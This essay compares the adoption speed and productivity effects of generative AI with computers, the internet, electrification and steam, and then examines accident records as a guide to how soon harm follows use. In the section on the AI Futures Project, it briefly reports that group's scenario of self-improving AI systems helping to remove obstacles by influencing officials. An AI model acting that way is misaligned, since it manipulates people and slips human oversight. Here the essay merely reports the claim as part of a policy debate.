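How fast AI seems to be spreading depends heavily on the measure. The share of adults who use AI at all gained over six times as many percentage points a year as the share of working hours that are AI-assisted, but the share of hours grew faster in proportional terms. If the share of hours kept gaining 1.5 points a year, it would reach half in about 30 years. If it kept growing by 33% a year, it would take about seven. Neither is a forecast, because early figures don't show where adoption will level off.

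The figures for hours are also imprecise. Workers report how many days they used AI and choose a range, such as one to four hours, for the time they spent on it each day. The published article puts AI use at between 1% and 7% of working hours in late 2024, depending on where in those ranges the true times were. The time savings are based on workers' guesses about how long the same work would have taken without AI.

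Use is also uneven among people who do similar work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their tasks they regularly used generative AI for. More than 20% of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. For every task, no more than 70% of the workers who perform it used AI for it. The researchers call this adoption "widespread but shallow". They also find that people who have used AI for longer use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that use will deepen as workers gain experience.

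Firm surveys can give very different results depending on whether they measure the share of firms that use AI or the share of employees who work at those firms. Allen reports that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025, while a survey of executives suggested that 78% of employees worked at firms that used it. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of US firms but have 56% of the jobs. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, adoption would be 0.9% by share of firms and 56% by share of employees.

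Surveys of workers show higher AI adoption in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms show the opposite (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*).

### Clocks started at ChatGPT, GPT-2 and AlexNet

Esposito and Zhang divide the histories of AI and personal computers into three stages: a scientific or engineering breakthrough, a first usable product, and a mass standard. For AI, these are AlexNet (2012), an image-recognition program that started the current wave of AI research; GPT-2 (2019), an early language model from OpenAI; and ChatGPT (2022). For personal computers, they are the microprocessor (1971), the Apple II and two rivals (1977), and the IBM PC (1981). Esposito and Zhang both work for micro1, a company that recruits experts to help train AI systems.

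Esposito and Zhang count from the first usable product, but their figures and the survey data also allow the same comparison from the other two stages.

| Start of the count | Workers using generative AI | Workers using computers | Workers using the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-market product (ChatGPT, IBM PC, commercial internet) | 41% after 3 years | 25% after 3 years | 16% after 2 to 3 years |
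| First usable product (GPT-2, Apple II, commercial internet) | 45% after 7 years | 25% after 7 years | 42% after 6 years |
| Breakthrough (AlexNet, microprocessor) | 45% after 13 years | 25% after 13 years | – |

AI use is well ahead of computer use when both are counted from the same stage. The lead disappears only when the stages don't match, as when AI is counted from AlexNet and computers from the IBM PC, which gives 45% for AI after 13 years and 46% for computers after 12.

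The comparison with the internet depends much more on the start date chosen for AI. AI use is far ahead when counted from the release of ChatGPT and about level when counted from GPT-2. The internet figures are also uncertain. The reported share of workers using the internet rose from 26% in 2000 to 42% in 2001, and a change in the survey may explain part of that increase.

GPT-2 is a doubtful match for the Apple II. Customers could buy an Apple II in a shop, whereas OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as a research model, with no consumer product. Counting from GPT-2's release adds more than three years in which very few people could have used generative AI for their jobs. The argument for counting from then is that early PCs were also of little use to most people, and Bick and colleagues acknowledge that counting from 1977 would make PC adoption look slower.

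To predict how quickly people will take up a new AI system once they can get it, it is best to count from the release of a usable product. A count from AlexNet also includes the ten years researchers needed to turn that breakthrough into ChatGPT, so it is more relevant to predicting how long the next breakthrough might take to affect the economy.

Esposito and Zhang also compare use at home. They report that 39% to 45% of adults used generative AI five to six years after GPT-2. Household internet access reached that level in about the same time, but household PC ownership took 22 years and electric service took 26. The 39% and 45% appear to be old and new estimates from the same 2024 surveys, so the range isn't evidence of growth. The AI figures also count individual adults, while the others count whole households. A family of four with one computer counted as a PC household even if only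 one of them used it.

### Cheap software and missing early data

ChatGPT was much easier to start using than the PC. An office that wanted computers in 1984 had to buy expensive machines, and a household that wanted the internet in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and a subscription. By 2022, about 97% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access, and any of them could try ChatGPT for free. AI use therefore grew quickly at first largely because people had already spent decades buying computers and building networks.

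Bick and colleagues conclude that equal adoption of AI and PCs at work doesn't mean the two are equally useful, because people will try a free tool for a much smaller benefit than would justify buying a computer. Low cost is still a reason to expect AI to spread quickly. The same should be true of future AI software, at least while companies keep it cheap and it runs on devices people already own. It wouldn't be true of robots, for example, which someone has to build and deliver.

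A closer comparison would be with other free services that appeared when most people were already online, such as social networks. AI adoption might not look unusually fast beside the fastest-growing of these. Neither Bick and colleagues nor Esposito and Zhang make that comparison.

The early data on computers are also poor. The government first asked about them three years after the IBM PC appeared, so nobody can compare AI's first two years with the same period for computers. It asked workers about any "computer", which in 1984 included terminals connected to large central machines. Some of the 25% were therefore using technology older than the PC, so counting only PC users would lower that figure and increase AI's lead.

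### Which claims of "fastest ever" hold up

AI companies and commentators often make broader claims than these surveys can support. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) states that AI "differs from prior technologies in its unprecedented adoption speed" and mentions that electricity took more than 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it. But each farm needed a power line, so this comparison mostly shows that software is easier to deliver than electricity.

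User counts published by companies are even harder to compare with older technologies. OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly ChatGPT users in December 2024, less than 4% of the world's population. IBM could count the PCs it sold but not how many people used one each week. User counts also favour recent technologies because more people are alive and online to use them.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* avoids part of this problem by using shares of the US population. It extrapolates from older technologies that one released in 2022 should take around ten years to spread. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach weekly use by 10% of the population, and about six more months to reach 30%. That tripling is hard to reconcile with the results of Bick and colleagues, in which the share of adults using any generative AI rose only from 46% to 52% between November 2024 and May 2025, so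 the two ChatGPT figures may not measure quite the same thing. Epoch AI's figure for daily use is much lower, at 7.4%, which is below the 10% threshold from which it measures adoption times.

The claim that generative AI has spread faster than computers did among American workers is well supported. It holds for every matched starting date, and the known error in the 1984 data biases the comparison against it. Whether AI has spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date, both for workers and for all adults. About 62% of adults used generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The internet took seven years to reach roughly that level, but so did generative AI if counted from the release of GPT-2.

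These surveys compare AI with only a few earlier technologies, too few to show that its adoption is the fastest in history. They also give little reason to think that AI has become part of production unusually quickly. Esposito and Zhang note that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after the first long-distance power line from Niagara Falls. Seven years after GPT-2, workers were using generative AI in about 6% of their working hours. A share of working hours isn't equivalent to a share of factory power, so the figures can't show which technology was ahead, but AI has no obvious lead.

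## Case histories of slow adoption and whether their causes apply to AI

Electric motors are the usual example of a technology that took decades to raise productivity. The economist Paul David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used them to explain why computers had not yet made American workers much more productive. Another economist, Robert Solow, had complained that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that people in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electricity.

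### From line shafts to separate motors

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. In 1899, electric motors still made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, and only about 3% of homes had electric light. According to David, both shares took roughly another two decades to reach half.

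Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains the delay using reports by engineers and factory owners of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected them to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work.

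The first owners to use electricity replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. This suited small workshops, because small steam engines were inefficient. For large factories, making their own steam power was still cheaper than buying electricity from the early central power stations, and using a motor to turn the same shafts did little to change how the factories worked.

In the 1890s some factory owners moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 workshops. Workers could stop one group without stopping the rest, and factories with group drive typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

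Unit drive gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because separate motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one. Its main benefit came from removing the overhead shafts, which let owners arrange machines in the order of the work and install cranes anywhere. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, said in 1901 that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. His examples came from owners who had chosen electricity and were willing to talk about it, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

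Motors reached 25% of capacity in 1909 and 78% in 1929. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. The index Devine uses implies that it grew by about 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital rose by about half in that decade, after falling by half over the previous forty years. That fits Devine's explanation, since owners who rearranged their factories should have got more out of the same buildings and machines.

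The timing doesn't prove that electricity caused the rise. *The Modern Productivity Paradox in a Not-Too Distant Mirror* (David, 1989) reports that productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing between the 1910s and the 1920s. This points to a cause that reached nearly every industry, and electricity is a good candidate. But Congress also restricted immigration in the early 1920s, which gave employers in every industry another reason to save labour.

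### When steam and computers paid off

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because most industries use them and they keep improving. To compare their effects, they use growth accounting, which divides growth in output per worker among its sources. A technology adds to this growth when each worker has more equipment and when the technology itself becomes cheaper or better.

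The equipment part is the technology's share of national income multiplied by the growth in equipment per worker. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, British steam engines accounted for about 1.2% of national income and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, so the extra engines added about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. Better engines added another 0.06, and railways added 0.26.

Crafts (2003) made these estimates for Britain in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* and compared them with estimates for American computing and communications equipment.

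| Technology and period | Contribution to yearly growth in output per worker (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Steam in Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam in Britain, 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam in Britain, 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam in Britain, 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| Steam in Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and communications in the US, 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computing and communications in the US, 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
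| Computing and communications in the US, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam didn't supply as much of Britain's power as water until 1830. In textile mills, a unit of steam power cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines used far less coal, but mills couldn't run them economically until engineers designed better boilers in the 1840s. Crafts estimates that the largest gains came after about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

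Roots of Progress (2024), an essay on slow transitions, starts the story earlier, with Thomas Newcomen's mine pump of 1712. Engines at that time were too heavy to move themselves and could only push back and forth. Two centuries later, farmers were still ploughing with horses. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because people needed them to carry goods to and from stations.

Computers contributed to growth much sooner than steam did. Even when Solow complained that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics, they were adding more to yearly growth than steam ever had. Crafts (2001) suggests in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* that the real puzzle is why people expected more from computers sooner.

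The comparison between computing and steam holds despite some problems. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, which raises computing's measured contribution. Crafts's rough correction would lower the 1974–1990 figure from 0.68 to about 0.5, still above steam's highest. The choice of start date doesn't reverse the result either. Companies began selling computers around 1951, about 45 years before computing's peak period in the table, while steam's peak period began about 80 years after Watt's patent and nearly 140 years after Newcomen's pump. Neither set of estimates includes gains in other industries that nobody could trace to the technology.

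Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, infers that societies have become better at using new technologies, and expects AI to raise productivity sooner than earlier general-purpose technologies did. The inference may be right, but it is based on three technologies in two countries. Computers also became cheaper far faster than steam engines, which could explain the difference even if organisations were no quicker to change.

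A technology with a small early effect can still have a large one later. In a later article on AI, Crafts argues that the Industrial Revolution mattered mostly because people found a new way of inventing things, which raised growth in the long run. He thinks AI could do the same by making research more productive.

### The argument that AI is normal

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of electrification. Their argument that AI's economic effects will take decades has four main premises, one for each stage between a new method and its full use.

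The premise about invention is that better AI methods change little until somebody turns them into products. Test scores can therefore be a misleading guide to AI's practical effects. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, and a lawyer's hardest work has no single correct answer to grade.

Products develop slowly when mistakes do serious damage and developers can't simulate the task. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took two decades because developers could expand road testing only as fast as safety allowed. Developers may also have to repeat the learning in each industry or even each company, because much of what employees know is unwritten.

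Adoption is slow too, especially for important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. They argue that users have good reason to be careful. The health software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

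Finally, organisations, laws and habits have to adapt, as factories did to electric motors. Developers learn from use what to build next, so a delay in use also delays better products. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument holds however fast AI methods improve, but it depends on their view that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from deployment.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reduces the essay to a prediction that AI won't soon become general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice people will make to keep humans in charge of it. The history of electrification is evidence about the prediction, but not about whether companies under competitive pressure will keep humans in charge.

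### The reply from the AI Futures Project

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious. A hospital needed meetings, a contract and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing. The paper cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although the survey apparently covered only doctors who already used language models.

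It also argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because people can consult it much as they would an assistant. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the AI Futures Project concludes that the two decades self-driving cars have taken reflect how much data AI systems needed, which could change.

Its main argument is that the important adopters in its forecasts are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model as soon as they have it. If AI starts to improve itself within two to ten years, as the group expects, its capabilities could become extreme before most of the economy has adapted. Those systems could then help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

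The history of factory electrification is poor evidence against a fast takeoff in AI capabilities, because a laboratory that uses its own model has almost no adoption lag and such a takeoff doesn't require anyone else to reorganise. That history also can't settle whether AI research can speed up enough to cause such a takeoff.

The reply is less convincing for the wider economy. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT still works in the same hospital, with the same appointments and the same responsibility for the result. This is similar to a factory replacing its steam engine with an electric motor but keeping the old shafts. The AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories.

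### Which delays apply to software

David thought durable equipment was the main reason electrification started slowly. Owners had little reason to tear down a factory that still worked, and Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that used electrically driven line shafts until 1962. Online AI mostly avoids this delay, because a firm can start using it without scrapping anything. Old software can still delay adoption, for example if a bank keeps its accounts in a system that new programs can't easily read. AI that writes software well could replace such a system or build a connection to it, but replacing a furnace or a warehouse would also require people or robots to do the physical work.

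Infrastructure should also delay AI less than it delayed electricity, since the networks already exist. Even with electricity, factories did not have to wait for utilities, because they could buy their own generators. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers generated the power for 60% to 70% of factory motor capacity themselves. The equivalent constraint for AI is the supply of chips and electricity to run it. That supply could be ample if people ask a few questions a day but fall far short if AI did most office work.

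Steam power needed complementary inventions, such as better boilers and lighter engines, that took decades to develop. AI also needs complementary inventions, including tools that check its work and give it safe access to a company's records. AI may be able to write much of this software itself, which would shorten the delay considerably. This would save less time in areas such as medical treatment and driving, where developers can only discover faults through real use.

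A lack of skills may delay the adoption of AI less than it delayed earlier technologies, because people can give AI instructions in ordinary language and ask it how to use it. But they still need to know when it is wrong, and someone who lacks the expertise to do a job often lacks the expertise to check the AI's work.

Reorganisation is the hardest cause to judge. Second Thoughts notes that optimists about speed suggest AI may adapt itself to the job, so nobody would have to redesign the job around AI. Factory owners also used the electric motor as a straightforward replacement at first. The results disappointed them because power was such a small part of their costs, and the large gains came only after they rearranged their factories.

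Labour is a much larger expense than fuel. If wages are 60% of a firm's costs and AI reduces them by a fifth without any other change, the firm's costs fall by 12%, compared with less than 1% for a factory that used a quarter less fuel. AI that could do whole jobs might therefore pay off before any reorganisation, unlike the electric motor. AI that only speeds up some tasks would be more like the motor, because the time saved on one step is often lost waiting for the next.

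The need for permission also delays adoption, and the history of motors offers little evidence about it. Before adopting AI, a hospital may need a regulator's approval, an insurer's agreement and someone to take the blame for mistakes. AI could prepare the paperwork, but it couldn't decide on the hospital's behalf to accept the risk. Letting AI install itself might slow approval, since the hospital would understand the system less well. Competition pushes towards faster adoption. Second Thoughts gives the example of Uber, which ignored taxi laws and grew anyway.

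AI that did its own integration would therefore remove much of the delay in office work, but much less of it in physical industries or regulated professions. Progress across the whole economy could still be fast if office work makes up enough of it.

AI researchers seem to expect a long delay between capability and adoption. In a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the estimate for full automation of labour was 2116. That gap is 69 years, down from 104 in the previous survey a year earlier. An expectation that changes this much in a year is weak evidence about the true delay, and Sarma and colleagues warn that wording alone can change such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

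### Spread and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar argument to countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he claims that a country overtakes its rivals more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding gives much of the credit to America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into many industries.

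Ding's most useful case is Japan, because it didn't overtake the United States, so he isn't studying only countries that succeeded. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and in important parts of the semiconductor industry in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to become the stronger economy. Ding argues that it failed to because computing spread more slowly through the rest of its industries. But he has only three industrial revolutions to study, and each has rival explanations. Japan's financial crash in the early 1990s, for example, could also explain why it fell short.

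Ding's theory is about which country gains an advantage, so it provides little evidence about takeoff speed. A country can gain one by spreading a technology in forty years if its rivals take sixty. The theory would also apply less well to AI that needed few trained people to install it, since the skills Ding emphasises would then be less scarce. And if the AI Futures Project is right that laboratories and armed forces matter most, one country could gain a decisive advantage before AI had spread far in any economy.

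### What a few famous cases can show

David chose electrification because it resembled the puzzle he wanted to explain, in which a technology seemed to be everywhere while productivity grew slowly. That was reasonable for his purpose, but it means he selected the case for its delay. Steam and computing are included because they eventually mattered. The famous cases omit technologies that looked just as promising and then failed, as well as any important ones that produced gains too quickly to puzzle economists. They therefore probably make long delays look more common among successful technologies than they are.

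The evidence from factory electrification looks even stronger because several writers repeat it. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please! soon after David's death in 2023, applied his account to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, Kishtainy and Roots of Progress also use factory electrification. They add their own arguments, but they all rely on the same historical case, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. David was more careful than many who cite him. He noted that computers were spreading faster than the dynamo had, and in the 1989 version he warned that the analogy has many limitations if taken literally.

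A case history can still show how a delay works. Devine's engineers explain why a cheaper source of power changed little by itself and why moving the machines changed a lot, and a forecaster can check whether the same conditions hold for AI. But case histories can't establish what share of new technologies need such a reorganisation or how long it usually takes. Estimating either would require a list of general-purpose technologies chosen without regard to how fast they were adopted, with the same rule for dating when each one started and when its benefits appeared.

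Crafts's figures also include a much faster case, the railways. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and by the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track. Between 1830 and 1850, railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, more than stationary steam engines added in any period. Railways needed enormous investment, but their customers only had to buy a ticket or send a parcel. Using online AI is more like that than like rebuilding a factory. Railways were slow to arrive if they are counted as an application of Watt's engine, which came about sixty years earlier, but they raised productivity growth within twenty years of the Liverpool and Manchester's opening.

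## Accident records and how soon harm follows use

On the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, a locomotive ran over and killed the politician William Huskisson. His death shows that a technology can cause harm before it is widely used, but a single case doesn't show how long serious harm usually takes to appear or how much of it people fail to notice.

The number of accidents can rise simply because more people are using a technology. To see whether the technology is becoming more dangerous, researchers divide the number of accidents by exposure, the amount of use that could have led to an accident, such as miles travelled or reactors in operation.

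### Steam boilers

Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* dates the first deadly boiler explosion on a steamboat to 1816, when the *Washington* was on a trial run in Ohio. The explosion came nine years after Robert Fulton's steamboat began running on the Hudson, but it killed members of the *Washington*'s crew before their boat had entered service.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) measures exposure on the Mississippi and the other western rivers in person-miles, each being one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. The table adds up the paper's yearly figures for each of three five-year periods.

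| Period | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 449 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1848–1852 | 8,493 | 69 | 899 | 8 | 106 |
| 1856–1860 | 13,706 | 25 | 402 | 2 | 29 |

Between the first two periods, explosions quadrupled and deaths rose tenfold, but travel rose nineteenfold. The risk of dying in an explosion per mile traveled therefore fell by almost half, even though anyone following the news would have seen more and more disasters. The average explosion killed 13 people instead of five, probably because boats had become larger and more crowded.

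Part of the improvement came from better pumps. Most explosions happened at or near docks, where boats kept their fires burning while they loaded. The engine's main shaft drove the pumps that fed water to the boilers, so the pumps stopped when the boat did and the water could run low. Separate pumps that worked at the dock came into wide use shortly before 1852. (The steeper fall after that year followed a federal safety law.)

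By 1848–1852, steamboat boiler explosions killed about as many people per mile as American cars did in the mid-1940s, although the car figures are per vehicle-mile. A single collision on Lake Michigan accounted for 300 of the 474 steamboat deaths in 1860, and explosions for 125, according to an inspector's figures in Scientific American.

How soon a technology has its first accident depends on how much it is used as well as how dangerous it is. In the late 1820s, western steamboats had one explosion for every 26 million person-miles, and they carried about twice that much traffic in 1825. With a hundredth of the traffic, the same boilers would have averaged about one explosion every fifty years.

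Rare accidents should appear sooner with a technology that spreads quickly. If total use to date doubles every year, an accident ten times rarer than another will typically appear only about three years later. A chatbot with 100 million users should already have produced about 100 cases of any harm that affects one user in a million, if the harm is immediate.

### Asbestos

The harm from asbestos appears long after exposure. It causes almost all cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. The disease seldom appears less than 15 years after a person first breathes in the fibres, and it can take more than 60.

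Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues (2005), in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain*, found that yearly mesothelioma deaths rose from 153 in 1968 to 1,848 in 2001. Their preferred model, which relates deaths to past asbestos exposure, puts the peak of exposure in 1967. By 2000, exposure had fallen to about 4% of that peak. Someone who saw only the deaths might have thought the country was using more asbestos every year.

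Better diagnosis explains very little of the rise. The model implies that doctors were already identifying about 90% of cases in 1968, which would make the true number of deaths that year about 170.

Hodgson and colleagues expected about 90,000 mesothelioma deaths between 1968 and 2050, with 65,000 of them after 2001. In 2001, more than thirty years after asbestos exposure peaked, over 70% of the expected deaths were still to come, though most of the exposure that would cause them had already happened. The deaths up to 2001 provided almost no evidence of how dangerous the previous twenty years of exposure had been.

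Researchers could still forecast the harm fairly well once they had a register of deaths and understood the delay. Hodgson and colleagues predicted that mesothelioma deaths in Great Britain would peak at 1,950 to 2,450 a year between 2011 and 2015. According to the Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), deaths averaged 2,508 a year from 2011 to 2020 and fell to 2,146 in 2024. The forecast was slightly low, but much closer than one from the 1990s that predicted 2,700 to 3,300 deaths a year among men alone.

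In the 1920s, British doctors described asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs in people who worked with asbestos. This was well before the heaviest use of asbestos, between 1950 and 1980. People could therefore know that asbestos was dangerous long before they could count the deaths from the asbestos disease that takes longest to develop.

Mesothelioma is also unusually easy to trace to its cause, because it is rare and almost nothing except asbestos causes it. Asbestos causes ordinary lung cancer too, but doctors usually can't tell those cases from the ones caused by smoking. Even mesothelioma can be hard to trace to a particular job, because British death certificates record a person's last job, which may not be the one where they were exposed decades earlier.

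The countries that use the most asbestos now may also have the poorest records. *Projecting future mortality risk of pleural mesothelioma in Italy (2020–2034)* notes that Russia, China and India still use it heavily, and that such countries generally have missing or inadequate data on the resulting diseases. An average delay between use and disease calculated from the available registers therefore mostly describes countries that restricted asbestos.

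### Nuclear power

Nuclear accidents are much rarer than boiler explosions, and the damage they do varies far more. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) covers 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014 at reactors, mines, fuel plants and other nuclear facilities. Its dataset includes any unintended event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. To put all the harm on one scale, the paper counts each death as a $6 million loss.

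The rate of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million, measured per operating reactor, fell from the 1970s until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 and has been roughly stable since. The estimated rate is 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one a year among the world's nearly 400 reactors.

The rate alone gives little idea of the danger, because a few accidents do most of the damage. For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, the chance that the damage exceeds *x* million dollars is roughly

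(20/*x*)^0.55

In the 174 nuclear accidents that Wheatley and colleagues studied, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. The 2011 Fukushima accident accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage. Anyone who added up the losses in 2010, with more than sixty years of data, would have found less than half the total that they found a few years later.

Under this distribution, when the number of accidents doubles, the largest typically becomes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as costly, so the worst accident so far is a poor guide to the worst that could happen. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that even this distribution understates the extremes. The four largest releases of radiation form a separate cluster well above the rest, which may mean that accidents past a certain size run out of control. The evidence is thin because only 15 releases were large enough for the test.

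Among nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Wheatley and colleagues think safety improvements after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. But they also think the industry started reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median even if safety had not improved.

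Official severity ratings would have given a much less complete record. The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale rates events from 1 to 7, but Wheatley and colleagues found ratings for only 72 of their 174 accidents. They had ratings for 74% of the accidents in Western Europe and 20% of those in North America, so a study that relied on the ratings would greatly overstate Western Europe's share of nuclear accidents.

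Each level on the scale is supposed to be about ten times as severe as the one below, but in the data, cost rises by a factor of only about 2.7 per level. Fukushima would need a rating between 10 and 11 to fit the pattern. The scale isn't meant to measure cost, so the comparison alone would be unfair, but the largest releases of radiation are also rated lower than their size implies.

How soon harm followed the use of nuclear power depends on which harm is counted. An experimental reactor in Idaho started up in 1951 and partially melted down four years later, which led designers to change their rules. The costliest accident happened in 2011, sixty years after that reactor started. Early testing revealed a real danger but did not show how much damage it could eventually do.

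### Accidents missing from the record

Accidents are more likely to enter the record if they do a lot of damage. Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872) lists 1,046 explosions, mostly British, that killed 4,076 people. He thought that perhaps no type of boiler had exploded more often than the haystack, a large round boiler common at coal mines. Yet his list includes only 64 explosions for the group that contains haystack boilers, compared with 320 for ships' boilers. Haystack boilers usually stood in isolated places, so most of their explosions did too little damage to attract attention.

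Marten's list has about four deaths per explosion. An American insurer's records for 1880, quoted in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, have 259 deaths in 170 explosions, about 1.5 each. The boilers were different, but an insurer also has good reason to record explosions that hurt nobody, which may explain part of the gap.

Systematic records often begin only when a law requires them. British boiler owners, for instance, didn't have to report explosions until 1882. A law like this can make a technology look more dangerous just as it becomes safer. If people record 30% of accidents before the law and 90% afterwards, a fall from 100 accidents to 50 would appear in the records as a rise from 30 to 45.

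Near misses are even less likely to become public. For his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified documents and interviews to study accidents and false alarms in America's nuclear forces. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder and shot at it. His warning set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots in nuclear-armed planes prepared to take off before an officer stopped them.

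Nobody was hurt, the armed forces had military reasons for secrecy, and the people responsible had careers to protect. Sagan's account came out 31 years later. Near misses show that the system wasn't perfectly safe, even though a list of accidental nuclear detonations would be empty. But something prevented disaster in each case, so near misses alone aren't enough to estimate its probability.

Two incomplete lists can provide an estimate of how many accidents are missing from both. Suppose one list has 200 accidents, another has 150, and 30 are on both. The first list then contains 20% of the accidents on the second. If it also contains 20% of all accidents, the total is 200/0.2, or 1,000. In general,

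*N* = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of accidents they share. The lists in the example name 320 different accidents, so about 680 are missing from both. The estimate is rough, because an overlap of 30 could easily have been somewhat larger or smaller by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 700 to 1,300.

The method works only if an accident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Lists compiled from the same newspapers fail this condition. Suppose newspapers reported only 400 of the 1,000 accidents, and two researchers drew lists of 200 and 150 at random from those reports. The first list would contain half of the reported accidents, so about 75 of the 150 accidents on the second list would also be on the first. The estimated total would then be 200 × 150/75, or about 400, which omits the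 600 accidents that the newspapers didn't report.

Severity causes a similar error, because deadly accidents are likely to be on both lists and minor ones on neither. Estimating deadly and harmless accidents separately reduces this error. Lists that cover different places cause the opposite error, because they share too few accidents, which makes the estimated total too large.

The steamboat data come from at least partly independent sources. Earlier historians had relied on newspapers and government reports, and Denault added explosions from directories of steamboats and their losses. A directory can include the loss of an obscure boat that no newspaper mentioned, although both kinds of source are more likely to include severe explosions than minor ones.

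### Databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. People submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. Before 2022, the yearly number was always below 100.

The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news stories in many languages. It found 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. According to Stanford HAI, human editors produce more reliable entries but work more slowly and favour prominent cases and English-language news.

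Both counts have risen sharply, but they would probably have done so even if AI had become no more harmful per use, because people use AI much more than they did and journalists write about it more. Steamboat deaths also rose while travel was becoming safer. AI has no measure of exposure comparable to person-miles. Dividing the counts by the working hours that involve AI, for example, wouldn't suit scams, because a few criminals can target millions of people who don't use AI themselves.

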